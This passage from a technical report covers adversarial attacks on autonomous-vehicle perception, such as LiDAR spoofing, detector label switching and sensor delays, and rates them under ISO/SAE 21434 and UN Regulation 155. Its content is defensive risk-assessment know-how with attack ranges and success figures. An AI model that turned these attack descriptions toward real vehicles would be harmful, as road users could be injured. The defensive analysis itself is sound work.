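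The attributes are too coarse to replace numbers. A vehicle at 5 km/h and one at 60 km/h both count as moving, and the continuity attribute does not specify how many frames the attack succeeds in or at what distance. The graphs are more useful for finding a condition that a threat model has left out, such as a second sensor that would correct the error. Of the 59 attacks on detection or localisation in the survey, researchers had evaluated only four against a system that combines sensors.

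The graphs also depend on the driving software. Researchers have attacked a neural prediction model that Apollo uses only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. The software makes no prediction for an object that is barely moving, so a published attack that makes a parked car appear to be about to drive off might have no effect on Apollo. A threat model should therefore name the software version. It should also describe the traffic scene, because delays and misread signs lead to a crash only in certain situations.

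The survey lists 12 threats that it considers overlooked, and its researchers tried three of them on recorded nuScenes data:

- An attacker makes the detector switch between calling an object a car and a motorcycle. After half a second of this, the tracker dropped the original car, and the new track was too short for a prediction.
- An attacker slows the processing of one sensor so that its data no longer match the other's. With LiDAR data one second late, the detector missed a vehicle 10 m ahead.
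- An attacker shifts the vehicle's estimate of its own position by less than a metre. In one scene, the prediction module then expected another car to accelerate towards the vehicle.

The label-switching attack looks the most practical because the attacker doesn't have to hide the car or move its bounding box precisely. The DejaVu study had already tested mismatched sensor data, but its attacker needed access to the vehicle's network. In all three experiments, the researchers inserted errors directly into the data, so the results show how the software responds to them, not whether a sticker or laser could cause them. Most of the other nine threats combine known attacks, for example on camera and LiDAR at once. The survey excludes attacks through vehicle networks, so it does not cover false data in shared perception.

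### Rating an attack under ISO/SAE 21434

Vehicle manufacturers assess threats more generally. ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), expresses risk in terms of an attack's impact and its feasibility, meaning how easy it is to carry out. The standard covers series-production vehicles, not prototypes.

*Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) describes the risk assessment procedure. The assessor identifies what needs protection, such as a sensor or a braking command, and what harm could follow from interfering with it. The assessor then lists the possible attack paths and rates the feasibility of each as high, medium, low or very low. If several paths lead to the same threat, the assessor uses the rating of the easiest one. The assessor also rates the safety, financial, operational and privacy impacts, each from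 negligible to severe. Feasibility and impact together give a risk value from 1 to 5.

The standard recommends three methods for rating feasibility. The first is based only on how remotely the attacker can operate, and it rates attacks from farther away as more feasible. The second uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which also covers the attack's complexity, the access rights it needs and whether a user has to do something. The third, based on attack potential, adds up scores for five factors. It suits sensor attacks best because those factors include equipment and window of opportunity.

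*A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* (Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, 2025) reproduces the standard's scores. The table applies them to the laser attack, first for a team that has to develop the system, then for someone who obtains a finished one. The chosen scores are illustrative, and another assessor could defend different ones.

| Factor | Scores from easiest to hardest | Team that develops the system | Attacker with a finished system |
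|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 week 0, 1 month 1, 6 months 4, 3 years 10, 10 years 19 | 4 | 1 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 | 7 | 4 |
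| Total | | 22 to 32 | 8 to 18 |
| Feasibility | 0–13 high, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, 25 or more very low | Low to very low | High to medium |

The window of opportunity is hard to score because it covers both the type of access and the time available. Anyone can stand beside a public road and wait for the next car, which suggests a score of 0. But the attacker has only two or three seconds with each car, which suggests 10. EVITA, an earlier risk method with a similar scale, measures access time in days and months. Assessors who rate sensor attacks should therefore also record the window in seconds and frames, because the score alone would not show the most important limit on the attack.

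Röttgermann and colleagues expect the three recommended methods to give different ratings. They also tested HEAVENS, which many companies use and which leaves out elapsed time. Using their own conversion rules, they found that its rating matched the attack-potential rating in 189 of 256 combinations of scores and differed by one level in the rest.

EVITA also rates controllability, from C1, where an average person could avoid the accident, to C4, where nobody could. A driver watching the road could see the pedestrian in the laser example and brake, which suggests C1 or C2. For a driverless car, the closest rating is C4 unless another sensor detects the pedestrian.

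A planned addition to the standard may help manufacturers and suppliers agree on how strong a defence should be. *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (Wooderson, 2025) describes "targeted attack feasibility", the rating an attack should have once defences are in place. A manufacturer could, for example, ask a LiDAR supplier to reduce the feasibility of hiding a pedestrian from the sensor to "very low". The supplier would still need to know what speed, distance and attacker's equipment the rating assumes, since a sensor may resist a laser that covers a wide angle but fail against one focused on a single person.

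Wooderson expected publication in early 2026, but *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2026) still refers to a draft. According to *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* (Krzeszewski, 2025), work on a second edition of ISO/SAE 21434 itself was due to start in 2026 and take at least three years, with no change in scope or structure.

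### What UN Regulation 155 requires

The standard is voluntary, but many countries approve new vehicles under a binding regulation with similar aims, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Under this regulation, a manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system as well as approval for the cybersecurity of each vehicle type. The current consolidated text includes amendments in force since 10 January 2025.

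For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must identify the critical elements and carry out an exhaustive risk assessment, according to the summary in The Art of Service's *Vehicle type cybersecurity risk identification*. The assessment must consider how these elements interact with each other, the operating environment and external systems. That scope is broad enough to include a roadside projector or false data from another car. An annex lists threats and countermeasures for them, and manufacturers must also be able to respond to new vulnerabilities.

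The regulation applies to cars, goods vehicles, trailers with at least one electronic control unit, and quads with Level 3 automation or higher, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority. The page also says that the requirements correspond closely to ISO/SAE 21434. A manufacturer that follows the standard can therefore use much of the same work for approval, including its feasibility ratings.

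The text may change again. In April 2026, the United Kingdom proposed revising the list of threats (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R155*, 2026). The proposal covers false messages and Sybil attacks, in which one attacker pretends to be many participants. Both matter for shared perception, because a defence that compares data from several vehicles fails if most of that data comes from one attacker. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that at a UNECE session in September 2026, the working group was still reviewing other amendments, including separate approvals for components. Component approval would make it harder to assess the outcome for the whole vehicle, since a sensor maker can't know how the rest of the car will use its data.

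The NIS Cooperation Group's *EU Coordinated Risk Assessment* (2026) also examines these risks across EU member states, covering connected and automated vehicles and their supply chains.

### Worst-case and realistic attackers

Manufacturers can't test every attack, and the defences in the eight cases raise false alarms, slow the software or need extra hardware. Realistic limits on attacks help manufacturers decide which defences are worth these drawbacks. Most of the hiding patterns tested on production cars never worked, so a manufacturer that relied on the published per-frame rates could have spent much of its effort on attacks that don't affect its cars.

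However, many of these limits reflect the attacker's current equipment. Between 2023 and 2025, the maximum range of LiDAR spoofing against an approaching vehicle grew from 10 m to 110 m, and faster attacks have since made the deadline in shared perception less of a constraint. A car designed around either older limit could be on the road for another decade.

Limits set by the vehicle last longer than limits set by the attacker's equipment. A better laser does not change the car's braking distance, and a better printer does not give a distant sign more pixels in the camera image. Limits that depend on tracker settings and the way sensors are combined fall between the two, because the manufacturer can change them in a software update, which can make attacks harder or easier.

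Worst-case tests don't require predicting the attacker's equipment. Jia and colleagues' 2019 test of tracker hijacking was effectively a worst-case test, and years later a screen on the back of a car provided much of the control it had assumed. A manufacturer whose car stays safe even when researchers set the detector's output freely doesn't have to guess when such a screen will appear. If the car fails, the manufacturer still needs a realistic test to judge how urgent the problem is.

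A low success rate is not always reassuring either. Berdich and Groza, in *Cyberattacks on Adaptive Cruise Controls and Emergency Braking Systems*, simulate attacks from inside a car's network and link them to collision speed and injury. They warn that even a 5.5% success rate, which remained after one defence against LiDAR spoofing, may have severe consequences. The risk depends on what the 5.5% measures. If it is the share of vehicles that an attack affects, an attacker who targets 13 vehicles has a better than even chance of affecting at least one. If it is the share of independent frames in which the attack succeeds, the chance of fooling four given frames in a row is about one in 100,000, and a tracker with H = 4 would filter out almost every attempt.

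These figures don't show how often people will attempt the attacks. All eight cases come from researchers' own tests, and the feasibility rating in ISO/SAE 21434 measures how easy an attack is, not how many people want to carry it out. A manufacturer that excludes a threat because of an equipment limit can record what evidence would make it reconsider. For the laser attack on a tracker with R = 40, that evidence would be a demonstration at 114 m or more.
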